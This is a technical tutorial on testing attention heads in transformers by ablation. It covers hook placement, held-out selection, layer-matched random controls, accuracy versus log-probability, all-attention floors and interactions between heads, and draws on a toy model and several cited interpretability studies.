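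Ablating all the heads in a layer is a poor check for this mistake, because zeroing every channel gives the same result whether it is done before or after the multiplication, apart from any constant bias that the layer adds. A better check is to zero only head $k$, subtract the layer's new output from its original output, and confirm that the difference equals $z_k W_O^{(k)}$.

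## What follows when removing one head hurts the model?

If a researcher mean-ablates one head, making the replacement at the right point in the code, and the margin falls, the result supports the narrow conclusion that variation in the head's output affected what the model produced on these inputs, with this replacement and this metric.

The measured effect of removing a head depends on how the test is done. In the small model, removing H0 halves the margin but does not change accuracy. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that scores for published circuits also depend on the ablation method, and they argue that the choice of metric matters. The original test of one circuit used averages from only about seven examples per sentence template, few enough for sampling error to matter.

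A drop in performance after removing a single head does not support the conclusion that the head performs the computation, serves this task in particular, or carries the answer. One recent study shows how much checking even a narrower conclusion needs.

### A test on GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removed each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, one at a time, while the model did a copying task. The model read four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 of these sequences and, before measuring any head, split them evenly into a discovery set for choosing heads and a held-out set for testing them. Huang measured a head's effect as the fall in the correct word's log-probability, in nats (natural-log units), when that head was removed.

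Huang used zero ablation throughout and did not run mean ablation, so the results show the effect of removing each head's whole output, including its constant part. Huang acknowledges that part of any effect could come from inserting a value the model never saw in training.

Huang began by auditing existing code, which zeroed channels after the output projection had mixed the heads together. The resulting effects were almost uncorrelated with those from the correct placement, before the projection (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The two methods differed by 0.067 nats per head on average. That is only about a sixth of the effect of the heads eventually selected, though Huang calls the two comparable, but it is more than twice the average effect of a random head and enough to substantially reorder a ranking.

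With the hook in the right place, three of the top five heads on the discovery set were in layer 0, one was in layer 1 and one was in layer 11, the last layer. Huang then measured the same five heads on the held-out set and repeated the whole procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model.

| Average on held-out copying data, in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
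| Effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Effect of random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads: copying effect minus arithmetic effect | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads: the same difference | 0.011 | 0.023 |

A fall of 0.412 nats multiplies the probability of the correct word by about 0.66. The 0.412 is an average over five separate knockouts, each of one head, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads together.

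### Why selection and testing need separate data

A head can rank near the top because it matters or because measurement error inflated its measured effect. If none of the 144 heads had any real effect and the errors were independent, the top five would still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero on the data used to rank them. Their expected average on new data would be zero.

Reusing the discovery data would also make the comparison with random heads meaningless. The five selected heads have the highest average on the data used to rank them, so they would match or beat every random set of five even if the ranking were pure noise.

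On the held-out data, the selected heads beat all 1,000 random sets. The ranking of all 144 heads was also very similar in the two halves (rank correlation 0.974). Huang's split therefore suggests that chance played little part in the selection. Li and Subramani took the same precaution with whole circuits, which they extracted from 1,000 examples per task and tested on 200 others.

This kind of split does not protect against quirks that both halves share. In Huang's sequences, the answer always comes fourth and the repetition always starts after the full stop. A head that depends on this layout would pass the held-out test but might not help with copying in other sequences. Sequences of other lengths would be a harder test. Huang also split the data only once, so it is unclear how much the choice of heads depends on that split.

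### Building matched controls

Removing any part of a network may do some damage. A matched control estimates how much by applying the same intervention to other components of equal number. For the random control, Huang drew five heads from all 144, averaged their held-out effects and repeated this 1,000 times. If *k* of *B* random sets do at least as well as the selected heads, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

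No random set matched the selected heads, so *p* is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A small *p* means that the selected heads stand out from other heads, but it does not measure how much they matter to the model.

The layer-matched control has the same number of heads in each layer as the selected group. Each draw took three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. It excluded the selected heads, which could otherwise have ended up in their own control group, and it never used the same head twice, so one unusual head could not fill all three layer 0 places.

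Choosing control heads from the same layers as the ablated heads matters most in the early layers, because everything later depends on them. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) mean-ablated five layer-0 heads in the language model OLMo 1B while it continued sequences such as days of the week. Accuracy fell by 80.5 percentage points, but ablating random sets of five other layer-0 heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average. In Pythia 1B, removing five heads spread over later layers lowered accuracy by 69 points on a task about comparing years, while removing random heads from the same layers did not lower it. If the control heads had come from the whole model, the OLMo result might have looked as convincing as the Pythia result.

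Comparing the selected heads with one random set is not enough. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads that read images in a vision-language model. In one experiment they forced 100 heads at a time to attend to a chosen part of the image, and measured how much the probability of the right answer depended on whether that part contained the answer. Individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with a single draw could have supported almost any conclusion. The number of draws also limits the p-value, which cannot fall below 0.048 with 20 draws or 0.004 with 250.

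Controls can match the selected heads on more than layer. Kadir and Sonntag also matched heads by how much attention they gave to the image, and they built sets meant to cause general damage, including whole layers and random groups of 400 heads. Blocking these sets from reading the image changed their main measure by at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for their best selected set of 100 heads. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with ordinary random heads, because blocking those may do no harm.

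Small transformers can have too few heads to serve as controls. In a layer with eight heads, choosing three leaves five, which form only ten control groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, however large the effect. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) altered two of the four heads in a layer of Pythia-14M and used the other two as the control. The small model in the running example has one head per layer and so no layer-matched control. More test inputs would make each effect estimate more precise but would not add controls. In such a model, reporting every head's effect is better than relying on a p-value.

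### Accuracy near its floor and ceiling

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying sequences right. Huang also tested it on adding two numbers from 1 to 20, and it got none right, so its accuracy on that task could not fall any further. Copying accuracy can fall a long way, but only if the damage makes another word more probable than the correct one.

The following figures show how removing a head that contributes 3 points affects three hypothetical models, each with two possible outputs and a different starting margin.

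| Margin before | Margin after | Answer before and after | Fall in log-probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | Right, right | 0.05 |
| 1 | −2 | Right, wrong | 1.81 |
| −3 | −6 | Wrong, wrong | 2.95 |

Accuracy changes only in the second row, although the head contributes the same amount in all three. Log-probability changes in every row, but it falls about sixty times as much in the last row as in the first. Log-probability also cannot rise above zero, so the margin is the better measure when a model is almost certain of the right answer. In Huang's copying task, log-probability was not close to that limit. The correct word averaged −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 44%, which was usually enough to rank it first among tens of thousands of tokens.

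Trained models show the same pattern. In one of Xu's experiments, the model OLMoE-1B-7B had to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving an object. Mean-ablating five heads that attend to the giver's name reduced the average margin between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy rose by 0.6 points.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) reports that zeroing five layer-0 heads in OLMo 1B lowered accuracy on a copying task from 1% to 0.25%, or from 20 correct answers out of 2,000 to 5. The logit of the correct token fell from 2.56 to 0.99, which shows the damage far more clearly. But the model could hardly do the task even with those heads intact, so the fall is weak evidence that they help it to copy.

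Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploration but say accuracy can be useful for confirming a finding, since the researcher may ultimately care about whether the model gets the answer right.

### Does the head perform the computation?

Different computations can produce the same average drop. Suppose we replace H0 in the small model with a head that ignores the pointer and instead adds 3 to logit(A) − logit(B) for every A in memory and subtracts 3 for every B. Over all 64 inputs, the average margin is 6, and mean-ablating the new head lowers it to 3, as with the original H0.

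The new head helps on average only because the named cell is one of the four it counts, not because it looks that cell up. On 8 of the 64 inputs, the other three cells all hold the opposite letter, so the head outweighs H1 and makes the answer wrong. Removing it therefore raises accuracy from 87.5% to 100%, but halves the average margin. Removing the original H0 lowers the margin by 3 points on every input, whereas removing the new head has effects ranging from a 12-point drop to a 6-point rise.

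A similar doubt applies to Huang's heads. Three of the five selected heads are in layer 0, where no earlier head has recorded which word came before which, so a head there could find the fourth word by its position but not by the word before it. These three heads may prepare information for later heads, or do general processing that almost any input needs. Huang therefore does not claim that they compute the copying, and classes the finding as an intervention effect, which ranks above correlation and decodability but below specific causal contribution and mechanistic role.

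Attention patterns also don't show how much removing a head will affect the model. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables and has three heads per layer for attention between columns. On a task where the target was $a \times b + c$, they measured how spread out each head's attention was, from 0 (all on one place) to 1 (evenly spread). Heads 0 and 2 both scored 0.22 at layer 0. Removing head 2 there had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, the largest in the experiment, while removing head 0 had almost none. A second task with 50 input columns gave the same contrast at layer 0.

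Two heads can concentrate equally on different places, or read different things from the same place, so the result is not surprising. Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. Their data support only the claim that it is not sufficient. Head 1 never scored below 0.61 in the reported figures, yet removing it at layer 17 on the second task had about half the largest effect of removing head 2.

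When they damaged the input of the first task and restored one head's original output, all three heads repaired the prediction by similar amounts at their best layers. Head 2 repaired it most at layer 6, although removing that head did the most harm at layer 0. Anyone relying on the knockout alone would have concluded that one head at one layer was responsible, but the patching results suggest that other heads and layers contribute too.

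### Is the effect specific to the task?

To test specificity, Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. For the selected heads in GPT-2 small, the difference was 0.139 nats; removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large often enough to give *p* = 0.078. Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The selected heads again had a larger effect on copying than both controls, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and *p* rose to 0.274. These results do not show that the heads are specific to copying.

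In DistilGPT2 the difference was much larger, and *p* was 0.001. This may reflect a real difference between the models, but arithmetic is a poor comparison in both because neither got any sums right. GPT-2 small gave the correct sum a probability of around 0.06%. A change in such a small probability might reflect a weaker preference for digits after an equals sign rather than an effect on addition. A fairer comparison would be a task in a similar format that the model performs about as well but that requires no copying.

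Removing components can hurt one task much more than others. Li and Subramani separated the components unique to one task's circuit from those it shared with another's. For most tasks, removing the unique components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself. But removing the components unique to addition eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Changing the inputs can also show that a head's role is more general than its label suggests. Rivière and Trott looked for heads in Pythia-14M that help determine the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". They zeroed a head's query and key weights, so that its attention no longer depended on the input, then tested how well the model's representations of the word predicted human judgements of meaning. Disabling two candidate heads made these predictions worse than disabling the two control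 heads did. But when the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the candidates attended mainly to "of". It appears to attend to whatever word comes just before, which in the original sentences was always the informative one. The researchers also did not establish whether the heads would matter equally for an unambiguous word, as in "marinated pork".

### Does the head carry the answer or support a later component?

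A head can be essential without ever representing the answer. Suppose H0 adds nothing to the logit difference and only writes the address of the named cell, which H1 needs to find it. On A B B A with a pointer to cell 3, the results depend on what replaces H0's output:

| Replacement for H0's output | What H1 reads | logit(A) − logit(B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cell 3 (B) | −3 |
| Average over all inputs | All four cells equally | 0 |
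| Output on A B A A, pointer to cell 3 | Cell 3 (B) | −3 |
| Output on A B B A, pointer to cell 4 | Cell 4 (A) | +3 |

The knockout in the second row removes the whole margin, but that alone doesn't show what H0 holds. The fourth row shows that H0 carries the address, and the third rules out the answer, because a donor with a different answer but the same pointer changes nothing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists a related objection to mean ablation: it can remove variation the model depends on for its performance, which may not be the kind the researcher had in mind. Mean ablation removes all of this variation at once, whereas a well-chosen donor changes one thing at a time.

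Intervening at separate positions can provide similar evidence. Kadir and Sonntag blocked a set of 100 heads from reading the image while the model answered a multiple-choice question about it. Blocking them only at the last position, where the model produces its answer, had no effect (0.000). Blocking them only at the words of the question and the answer options had as large an effect (0.140) as blocking them everywhere (0.126). The heads brought in information from the image, but later components had to carry it to the last position.

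Xu interprets a group of eight heads in OLMoE-1B-7B as support of this kind. The heads attend to the preceding token, and mean-ablating them cut accuracy by 57.6 points on continuing sequences and by 37.6 points on recalling which city a person lives in. Heads with such a simple pattern are unlikely to compute the answers to both tasks, so later components plausibly build on their output. But removing the same heads raised accuracy by 26 points on the task of naming the recipient. Xu's interpretation is based on knockouts and attention patterns, and donor tests like those in the table would show what information the heads pass on.

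## What can the model still do when all its attention is removed?

If ablating one head lowers a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, that head may account for most of what attention contributes or very little of it, depending on how far accuracy would fall without any attention. A researcher can measure this by mean-ablating every head in every layer at once and checking what the model still gets right. This experiment has no standard name, and "all-attention control" is just a description. Only attention moves information between positions, so the ablated model's answer cannot depend on anything earlier in the sequence.

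### What remains in the residual stream

The averages come from the intact model, as they do when a researcher ablates one head, but here they replace the outputs of all the heads together. In the small model, the stream at the pointer's position becomes

$$x_5 = e(\text{pointer}) + p_5 + \mu_{H0} + \mu_{H1}$$

where $e(\text{pointer})$ is the embedding of the pointer token and $p_5$ is the embedding of position 5. Only the first term can differ between inputs. It comes from the readout token, the token at the position where the model produces its answer. The MLPs and normalisation in a trained model can only transform this sum. The output therefore depends on the readout token, its position and constants.

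Once constants replace the output of every head at the pointer's position, nothing reads the streams at the four cells, so ablating the heads at the cells as well doesn't change the answer. Ablating them does matter when the researcher scores the model at every position, for example by measuring how well it predicts each word of a text.

When the answers are balanced, both averages are 0 and the pointer's embedding adds nothing, so logit(A) − logit(B) is 0 on all 64 inputs. If every tie goes to A, the model is right on the 32 inputs whose answer is A and wrong on the other 32, so its accuracy is 50%. Accuracy is also 50% if every tie goes to B.

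The same reasoning gives a limit for any model. Let *R* be the readout token (together with its position, if that varies) and *Y* the correct answer. An output that depends only on *R* cannot be right more often than the best guess from *R*:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_r P(R = r)\, \max_y P(Y = y \mid R = r)$$

The corresponding lower limit on the average loss is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid R)$, the uncertainty left in the answer once $R$ is known. In the small model, the pointer identifies a cell but gives no information about its contents, so the ablated model's accuracy cannot exceed 50% and its average loss cannot fall below ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

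A researcher can calculate both limits from the data before running the model, so the control tests a definite prediction. The floor is the score the ablated model gets, which may be worse than the limit because the averages may be poor constants for the components that take them as input. Answers of several tokens need a separate limit for each token. In Huang's arithmetic task, for example, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts the next one, so the readout token can be part of the answer.

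### Checking the intervention

A score clearly above the limit means that the ablation has failed. If a researcher computes separate averages for A and B inputs, for example, those averages leak the answer. The two heads' averages add up to +6 for A inputs and −6 for B inputs, so the fully ablated model scores 100%. In a single-head experiment this error could be mistaken for a null result, but here it pushes the score above the limit.

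The control also catches code that misses a layer. If the code replaces H0 but skips H1, the small model still gets every answer right.

A stricter check keeps the pointer fixed and changes the cells. With all attention ablated, A B B A and B A A B, each with a pointer to cell 3, must produce the same logits, apart from rounding. Any larger difference means that information about the cells is still reaching the readout position. In a hybrid model, that information could be travelling through state-space layers, which the control would also have to ablate.

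However, like ablating a whole layer, replacing every head at once cannot show whether the code separates the heads correctly. Huang supplies tests for this, which run on a small version of GPT-2 before the experiment. They check that the hook zeroes the requested head's channels and leaves the others unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. A researcher who uses mean ablation could run the same tests with the average in place of zero.

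### How much of attention's contribution comes from one head?

The floor also provides a scale for the effects of single heads. The normalised effect of a head is

$$\frac{\text{score of intact model} - \text{score without the head}}{\text{score of intact model} - \text{score without any attention}}$$

In the balanced small model, the margin is 6 with both heads, 3 with either one and 0 with neither, so each head accounts for half of attention's contribution to the margin. The two shares add up to one because the heads' contributions add and neither head depends on the other. In trained models, the shares can add up to more or less than one.

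The shares still depend on the choice of score. Measured by accuracy, both shares in the small model are zero, because either head alone can produce the right answer. Normalising also magnifies noise when attention adds little to the score. If the intact model scores only 2 points above the floor, a sampling error of 1 point in a head's effect becomes an error of 50 percentage points in its share.

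### When one answer is more common

Suppose 80% of the inputs to the small model have the answer A. Each head then contributes an average of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = +1.8 to logit(A) − logit(B). With both heads mean-ablated, this difference is +3.6 on every input, so the model always outputs A and is right 80% of the time.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Accuracy when the answer is A | Accuracy when the answer is B | Average margin |
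|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.00 |
| H0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.08 |
| H0 and H1 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 2.16 |

The constant push towards A is a static prior, which mean ablation leaves in place. The 80% therefore reflects only how common A is, and isn't evidence that the model can find the named cell without attention.

Suppose another model has the same intact accuracy of 100% and the same floor of 80%, and ablating one head lowers its accuracy to 90%. Attention supplies only 20 points in this model, so the 10-point drop is half of attention's contribution. The same drop is only a tenth of the model's total accuracy, or a fifth of its accuracy above an assumed guessing rate of 50%.

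A floor measured by loss needs more careful interpretation. In the 80% case, the fully ablated small model gives A a probability of 97.3% on every input, and its average loss is 0.75 nats. A constant guess that gave A its true probability of 80% would have a loss of 0.50, and a coin flip would have 0.69. The pushes from the two heads add up to more than the data justify, which makes the ablated model too confident and its loss worse than the coin flip's. The 0.25 nats above the constant guess's loss come from inserting a bad constant, the kind of damage Li and Janson call spoofing. Treating the whole 0.75 as information that attention supplied would overstate attention's contribution.

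The simplest fix is to balance the answers in both the reference inputs and the test inputs. Balancing only the test inputs makes the prior useless but doesn't remove it. If the averages still come from data where 80% of the answers are A, the ablated model outputs A every time and scores 50%.

Balancing the answers overall may not be enough either. Suppose the answer is A on 80% of the inputs whose pointer names cell 1 or 2, and B on 80% of those whose pointer names cell 3 or 4. A and B are equally common overall, but a model could score 80% from the pointer alone. It might store this rule in the pointer's embedding or in an MLP, which the ablation leaves intact. The answers should therefore be balanced for each readout token.

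When balancing is impractical, researchers can report accuracy separately for each correct answer. In the table above, the scores of 100% and 0% show that the ablated model ignores the cells. Researchers can also measure a constant-guess baseline by choosing the most common answer on one set of data and scoring it on another. If the readout token is informative, the baseline should use the most common answer for each readout token. Reporting this baseline beside the floor makes it easier to tell missing information from damage caused by the ablation.

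### A fixed attention pattern can still carry information

"Static prior" can also describe an attention pattern that is the same on every input, though the head's output can still vary. Suppose the small model's H0 always attends to cell 3, whichever cell the pointer indicates. Replacing its pattern with its average pattern changes nothing, because the two are identical. The head still contributes +3 when cell 3 holds A and −3 when it holds B.

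This information helps when the pointer names cell 3. Over all 64 inputs, the head adds an average of 0.75 to the margin, because it adds 3 on the quarter of inputs that point to cell 3 and averages zero on the rest. Replacing the head's output with its average output removes the 0.75, but replacing its attention pattern with the average pattern removes nothing. A researcher who averaged only patterns would wrongly conclude that the head doesn't contribute to the margin.

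Models can rely on such heads to a surprising extent. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes a machine translation experiment by Raganato and colleagues, who replaced all but one head in each layer of the part of the network that reads the source text with fixed patterns based only on position. Translation quality did not suffer. The value vectors in the fixed heads still depended on the words, even though the attention weights no longer did.

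Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, replaced the attention patterns throughout three trained models. The task was to follow chains of symbols. Given the pairs *ab*, *bc* and *cd*, shuffled among pairs from other chains, the model had to start from *a* and return *b*, *c* and *d*. Each model had 12 layers with one head per layer, and most heads did nothing useful. Muşat gave these idle heads either uniform attention or attention only to their own position. Muşat gave each useful head a pattern with all its weight on the one position that the proposed mechanism required.

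The mean squared error rose from below 0.01 but stayed below 0.05. Each symbol was a vector of random numbers with variance 1, so always guessing zero would give an error of about 1. The models therefore still performed well when the researcher set where each head attended. Because the pairs were shuffled, the correct position for some heads must have changed from one sequence to the next. The experiment supports Muşat's account of which positions the heads read, but it does not show what the models could do without attention.

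### Flattening the attention of every head

Flattening every head's attention pattern is a weaker intervention than the all-attention control, because the value vectors still carry information about the input. Garg and Beck flattened the patterns of single heads. Results from the small model show how much information can pass through when every head is flattened.

With uniform attention over the four cells, each head averages their values, which are +3 for every A and −3 for every B. The sign of the average depends on which letter is more common, so the model outputs the majority letter in memory. When there are two As and two Bs, the logit difference is 0, and any guess is right for two of the four possible pointers.

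| Contents of the four cells | Number of inputs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 8 | 8 |
| Three of one letter, one of the other | 32 | 24 |
| Two of each | 24 | 12 |
| Total | 64 | 44 |

The model gets 44 of the 64 inputs right (68.75%). Its average margin is 1.5, a quarter of the original 6, because the named cell still supplies a quarter of what each head reads and the other three cells cancel out on average. Letting the heads attend to the pointer's own position too would shrink every logit difference by a fifth but would not change any answers.

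A researcher who mistook 68.75% for the floor would conclude that attention supplies about 31 points of accuracy, when it supplies 50. Unbalanced answers can hide the problem. If each cell independently holds A 80% of the time, the model with flattened attention scores 81.4%, barely above the 80% from always guessing A. The two controls look almost equivalent on these data, although only flattened attention lets information about the cells through.

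### Treating different models alike

Researchers can also compare models with different kinds of heads by ablating all attention at once. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore score perfectly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. To find out which rule each model had learned, they tested it on strings that had equal counts but were not properly nested, such as ")(".

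Some models had heads that tracked where the nesting rule was broken, that is, positions by which more parentheses had closed than opened. Ablating only these heads would have removed no heads in some models, one in others and several in the rest, which the researchers describe as comparing the models on an "unequal footing". They therefore flattened the attention of every head in every model.

Accuracy on strings like those in the training data fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the new strings often changed substantially. Accuracy on the new strings tended to fall in models with heads that always attended more to the positions where the rule was broken, and to rise in models with heads whose attention to those positions depended on whether the rule was broken at the end of the string. Heads of the second kind had apparently made the models less likely to follow the nesting rule.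 The changes in accuracy on the two sets of strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

The tiny fall on familiar strings might suggest that the models hardly needed attention there, but uniform attention can solve that task by itself. If a head reads +1 from each opening parenthesis and −1 from each closing one, and ignores the other tokens, its uniform average is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{number opened} - \text{number closed}}{\text{length}}$$

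This is zero exactly when the counts are equal, which is enough to classify every familiar string. Li and colleagues acknowledge that uniform attention can, in principle, check even the nesting. They suggest that the models may have had backup circuits that compensated for the ablation on familiar strings. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the models used the counts, which flattening the attention patterns did not remove.

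The all-attention control would have been a much harder test. The readout token was always the same end marker, and the familiar strings were split evenly between the two classes, so accuracy should have fallen to about 50%. It might have stayed a little higher, because the marker's position depends on the string's length. There are fewer distinct nested strings than unequal ones at each short length, and the researchers discarded duplicates, so length could give a slight clue to the class.

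Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with what they call mean ablation and got the same overall result. But they replaced each head's attention pattern with its average, so information could still travel through the value vectors here too.

Applying the same intervention to every model makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show which head caused the change. Li and colleagues therefore also flattened the heads one at a time. The effects were in the same directions but generally weaker, which supports their view that the two kinds of head had different roles.

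### Removing one whole layer

Researchers often ablate a single layer instead of the whole model. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, did this in a transformer with 51 million parameters, eight layers and 16 heads per layer. The model had learned to predict the text of short stories and to retrieve a code word mentioned earlier in a passage. Xu chose four heads in layer 0 whose outputs had become much more varied as the model learned the retrieval task, then zero-ablated different sets of heads in that layer. The following results are from training step 4,000.

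| Heads removed from layer 0 | Accuracy at retrieving the code word | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| The four selected heads | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the four heads caused 97% of the drop in retrieval accuracy that removing the whole layer caused, but only 5% of the rise in language-modelling loss. Much of what the layer contributes to predicting ordinary text therefore depends little on these four heads. Removing the other four heads raised the loss by nearly as much as removing the selected four, so the selected heads were not unusually important for ordinary text.

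Xu concludes that the remaining 12 heads contribute "essentially nothing" to retrieval. The evidence is good at step 4,000 but weaker earlier in training. At step 800, removing the four heads lowered accuracy from 0.982 to 0.396, and removing all 16 lowered it to 0.135. The four heads accounted for 69% of the total fall, and removing the other 12 as well lowered accuracy by a further 26 percentage points.

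Removing layer 0 isn't an all-attention control, since the heads in the other seven layers still worked. If the 512 possible code words were equally common, a constant guess would be right only 0.2% of the time, but the model scored 12.9% without layer 0. Some information about the code word was therefore probably reaching the output through later layers. With 0.2% as the baseline instead of 12.9%, the four heads account for 82% of the fall in accuracy, not 97%.

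Part of the language-modelling result's rise to 3.963 may also come from zero ablation removing constants that later layers rely on. Mean ablation would show how large that part is. Xu treats the whole-layer result as an upper bound on what a few heads in the layer could do. It is a useful reference point but not a strict bound, because a layer may contain heads that make the correct answer less likely, and removing those too can reduce the damage.

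A whole-layer ablation can be more informative when it has little effect. Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers of the same model lowered retrieval accuracy only from 0.843 to 0.826. Xu could therefore rule out that a large group of heads in those layers was doing most of the retrieval. Testing the heads one at a time could not have ruled this out. At step 10,000, the same ablation lowered accuracy from 0.995 to 0.941, so those layers may have contributed a little by then.

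### A layer that acts as a constant

Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, describe a layer whose contribution seems to be almost entirely static. They trained a three-layer transformer, with eight heads per layer, to continue sequences of vectors in which each vector followed from the one before:

$$a_n = c\,a_{n-1} + d$$

The number *c* and the vector *d* differed between sequences, and the model had to infer them from earlier vectors. Three vectors are enough, because $a_1 = c\,a_0 + d$ and $a_2 = c\,a_1 + d$ give two equations for the two unknowns. The last vector alone doesn't determine *c* and *d*, so the model needed attention to solve the task.

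Bhargav and Gu call the middle layer the "first layer" because they count from zero. Most of its heads attended mainly to the second vector in the sequence, and their outputs had little direct effect on the prediction. Bhargav and Gu then replaced the outputs of all eight heads with their averages over 1,000 samples, which raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They conclude that the outputs hardly depend on the input and that the layer effectively adds a bias, a constant that later components use.

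They chose mean ablation because zero ablation would also have removed such a constant. The result supports a slightly narrower conclusion than theirs, which is that variation in the layer's output had little effect on the prediction error. The output may still have varied in ways that later components did not use. Some variation is expected because the heads attended mainly to the second vector, whose value differed between sequences.

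It's also hard to judge how small the effect was, because the researchers didn't ablate all three attention layers to get a floor for comparison. The reported error doubled, but each figure has only one significant digit, so the actual error may have barely changed or risen as much as fivefold. The researchers scaled the vectors so that the longest in each sequence had a length between 1 and 2, spread over 40 dimensions. Guessing zero for a vector of that length would give an error between 0.025 and 0.1. A rise of 0.0001 looks negligible by comparison, but many vectors were shorter, especially in sequences that shrank over time, and guessing zero for those would give a smaller error.

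### Before the model has learned to use context

Researchers can also use these controls to find when in training a model begins to use context. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer that learned to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. For a long time the model only copied the entries it could see, and then its error on the missing ones fell suddenly. Before this drop, flattening the attention of every head left the error on missing entries at 0.2236, the same as with the original attention. The error on visible entries changed only from 0.00034 to 0.00032.

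This result alone would not show that the heads' outputs were useless, because the heads might already have been outputting an unselective average. A second test makes that explanation less likely. The researchers gave the early model the query, key and value weights from after the fall in error, and its performance still barely changed. The rest of the model evidently couldn't yet use the output of well-trained attention.

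Adler and colleagues came closer to a true all-attention control in three Pythia language models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They replaced every head's output with its average for the current token. For "October", for instance, they inserted the head's average output across every occurrence of "October" in a large body of text. The inserted value depends only on the readout token, so the limit on what the ablated model can do still applies. It also fits the rest of the stream better than a single average over all tokens would.

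Early in training, replacing every attention head's output with its average left the loss on real text unchanged at all three model sizes. The heads may still have been useful, since their average outputs could help the model predict which word tends to follow "October". But these predictions did not depend on the particular words before "October". The original and ablated models began to diverge around the time they learned induction, which is completing A B … A with B.

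A model can also use one part of its context long before it uses another. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026), a small transformer received a six-character string with *K* possible answers, followed by a two-character selector that determined which answer was correct. A model that read the string but ignored the selector could at best choose evenly among the *K* answers, which gives a loss of ln *K*. During training, the loss stayed within a few per cent of ln *K* for thousands of steps, then dropped nearly to zero. During that plateau, shuffling the selectors between examples made no difference, which confirms that the model wasn't using them.

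The model must already have been using attention to reach ln *K*, so ln *K* is not the floor for attention as a whole. The readout token for the first character of the answer was always the same separator, so the model could not have known the string without attention.

Sahasrabudhe also zero-ablated each head separately. Before the drop in loss, removing any one head raised the loss by at most 0.022 nats, which suggests that other heads could compensate. After the drop, removing any one of the four layer-0 heads raised the loss by between 3.1 and 3.7 nats. For comparison, ln *K* was 2.3 nats in the task with ten possible answers and 3.0 in the task with 20.

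Dividing these effects by ln *K* gives more than 100% of what the selector supplies for each of the four heads, and 159% for the largest effect. The most likely explanation is that the heads also carried information about the string, as Sahasrabudhe's description of their role implies. Replacing the heads' outputs with the zero vector may also have contributed to these effects, and Sahasrabudhe recommends repeating the test with average outputs. The all-attention control would provide a better denominator because it would remove both the string and the selector.

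## Why can a head that matters show no effect when it is removed?

Removing a head can leave a model's output unchanged because another part of the model supplies the same information, or because the chosen measure doesn't register the loss. With balanced answers, mean ablation gives these results in the small model:

| Heads ablated | Margin | Probability of the correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
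| None | 6 | 99.8% | 100% |
| H0 | 3 | 95.3% | 100% |
| H1 | 3 | 95.3% | 100% |
| H0 and H1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Ablating both heads reduces the model's accuracy to chance, but a researcher who ablated one head at a time and recorded only accuracy would conclude that neither matters.

### Measuring the interaction between heads

To detect this, a researcher can ablate both heads together and compare the result with the single ablations. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

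$$I_{01} = E_{01} - E_0 - E_1$$

Here $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the drops in the score after ablating H0 and H1 separately, and $E_{01}$ is the drop after ablating both. The interaction is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 for the margin, 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 percentage points for accuracy, and 49.8 − 4.5 − 4.5 = 40.8 percentage points for probability.

The heads do the same thing in all three calculations. The margin adds up their contributions, so removing one head doesn't change how much the other contributes. Accuracy depends only on whether the margin is above zero, and either head alone can keep it there, so removing just one doesn't change accuracy. Whether two heads interact therefore depends on the measure as well as on the heads.

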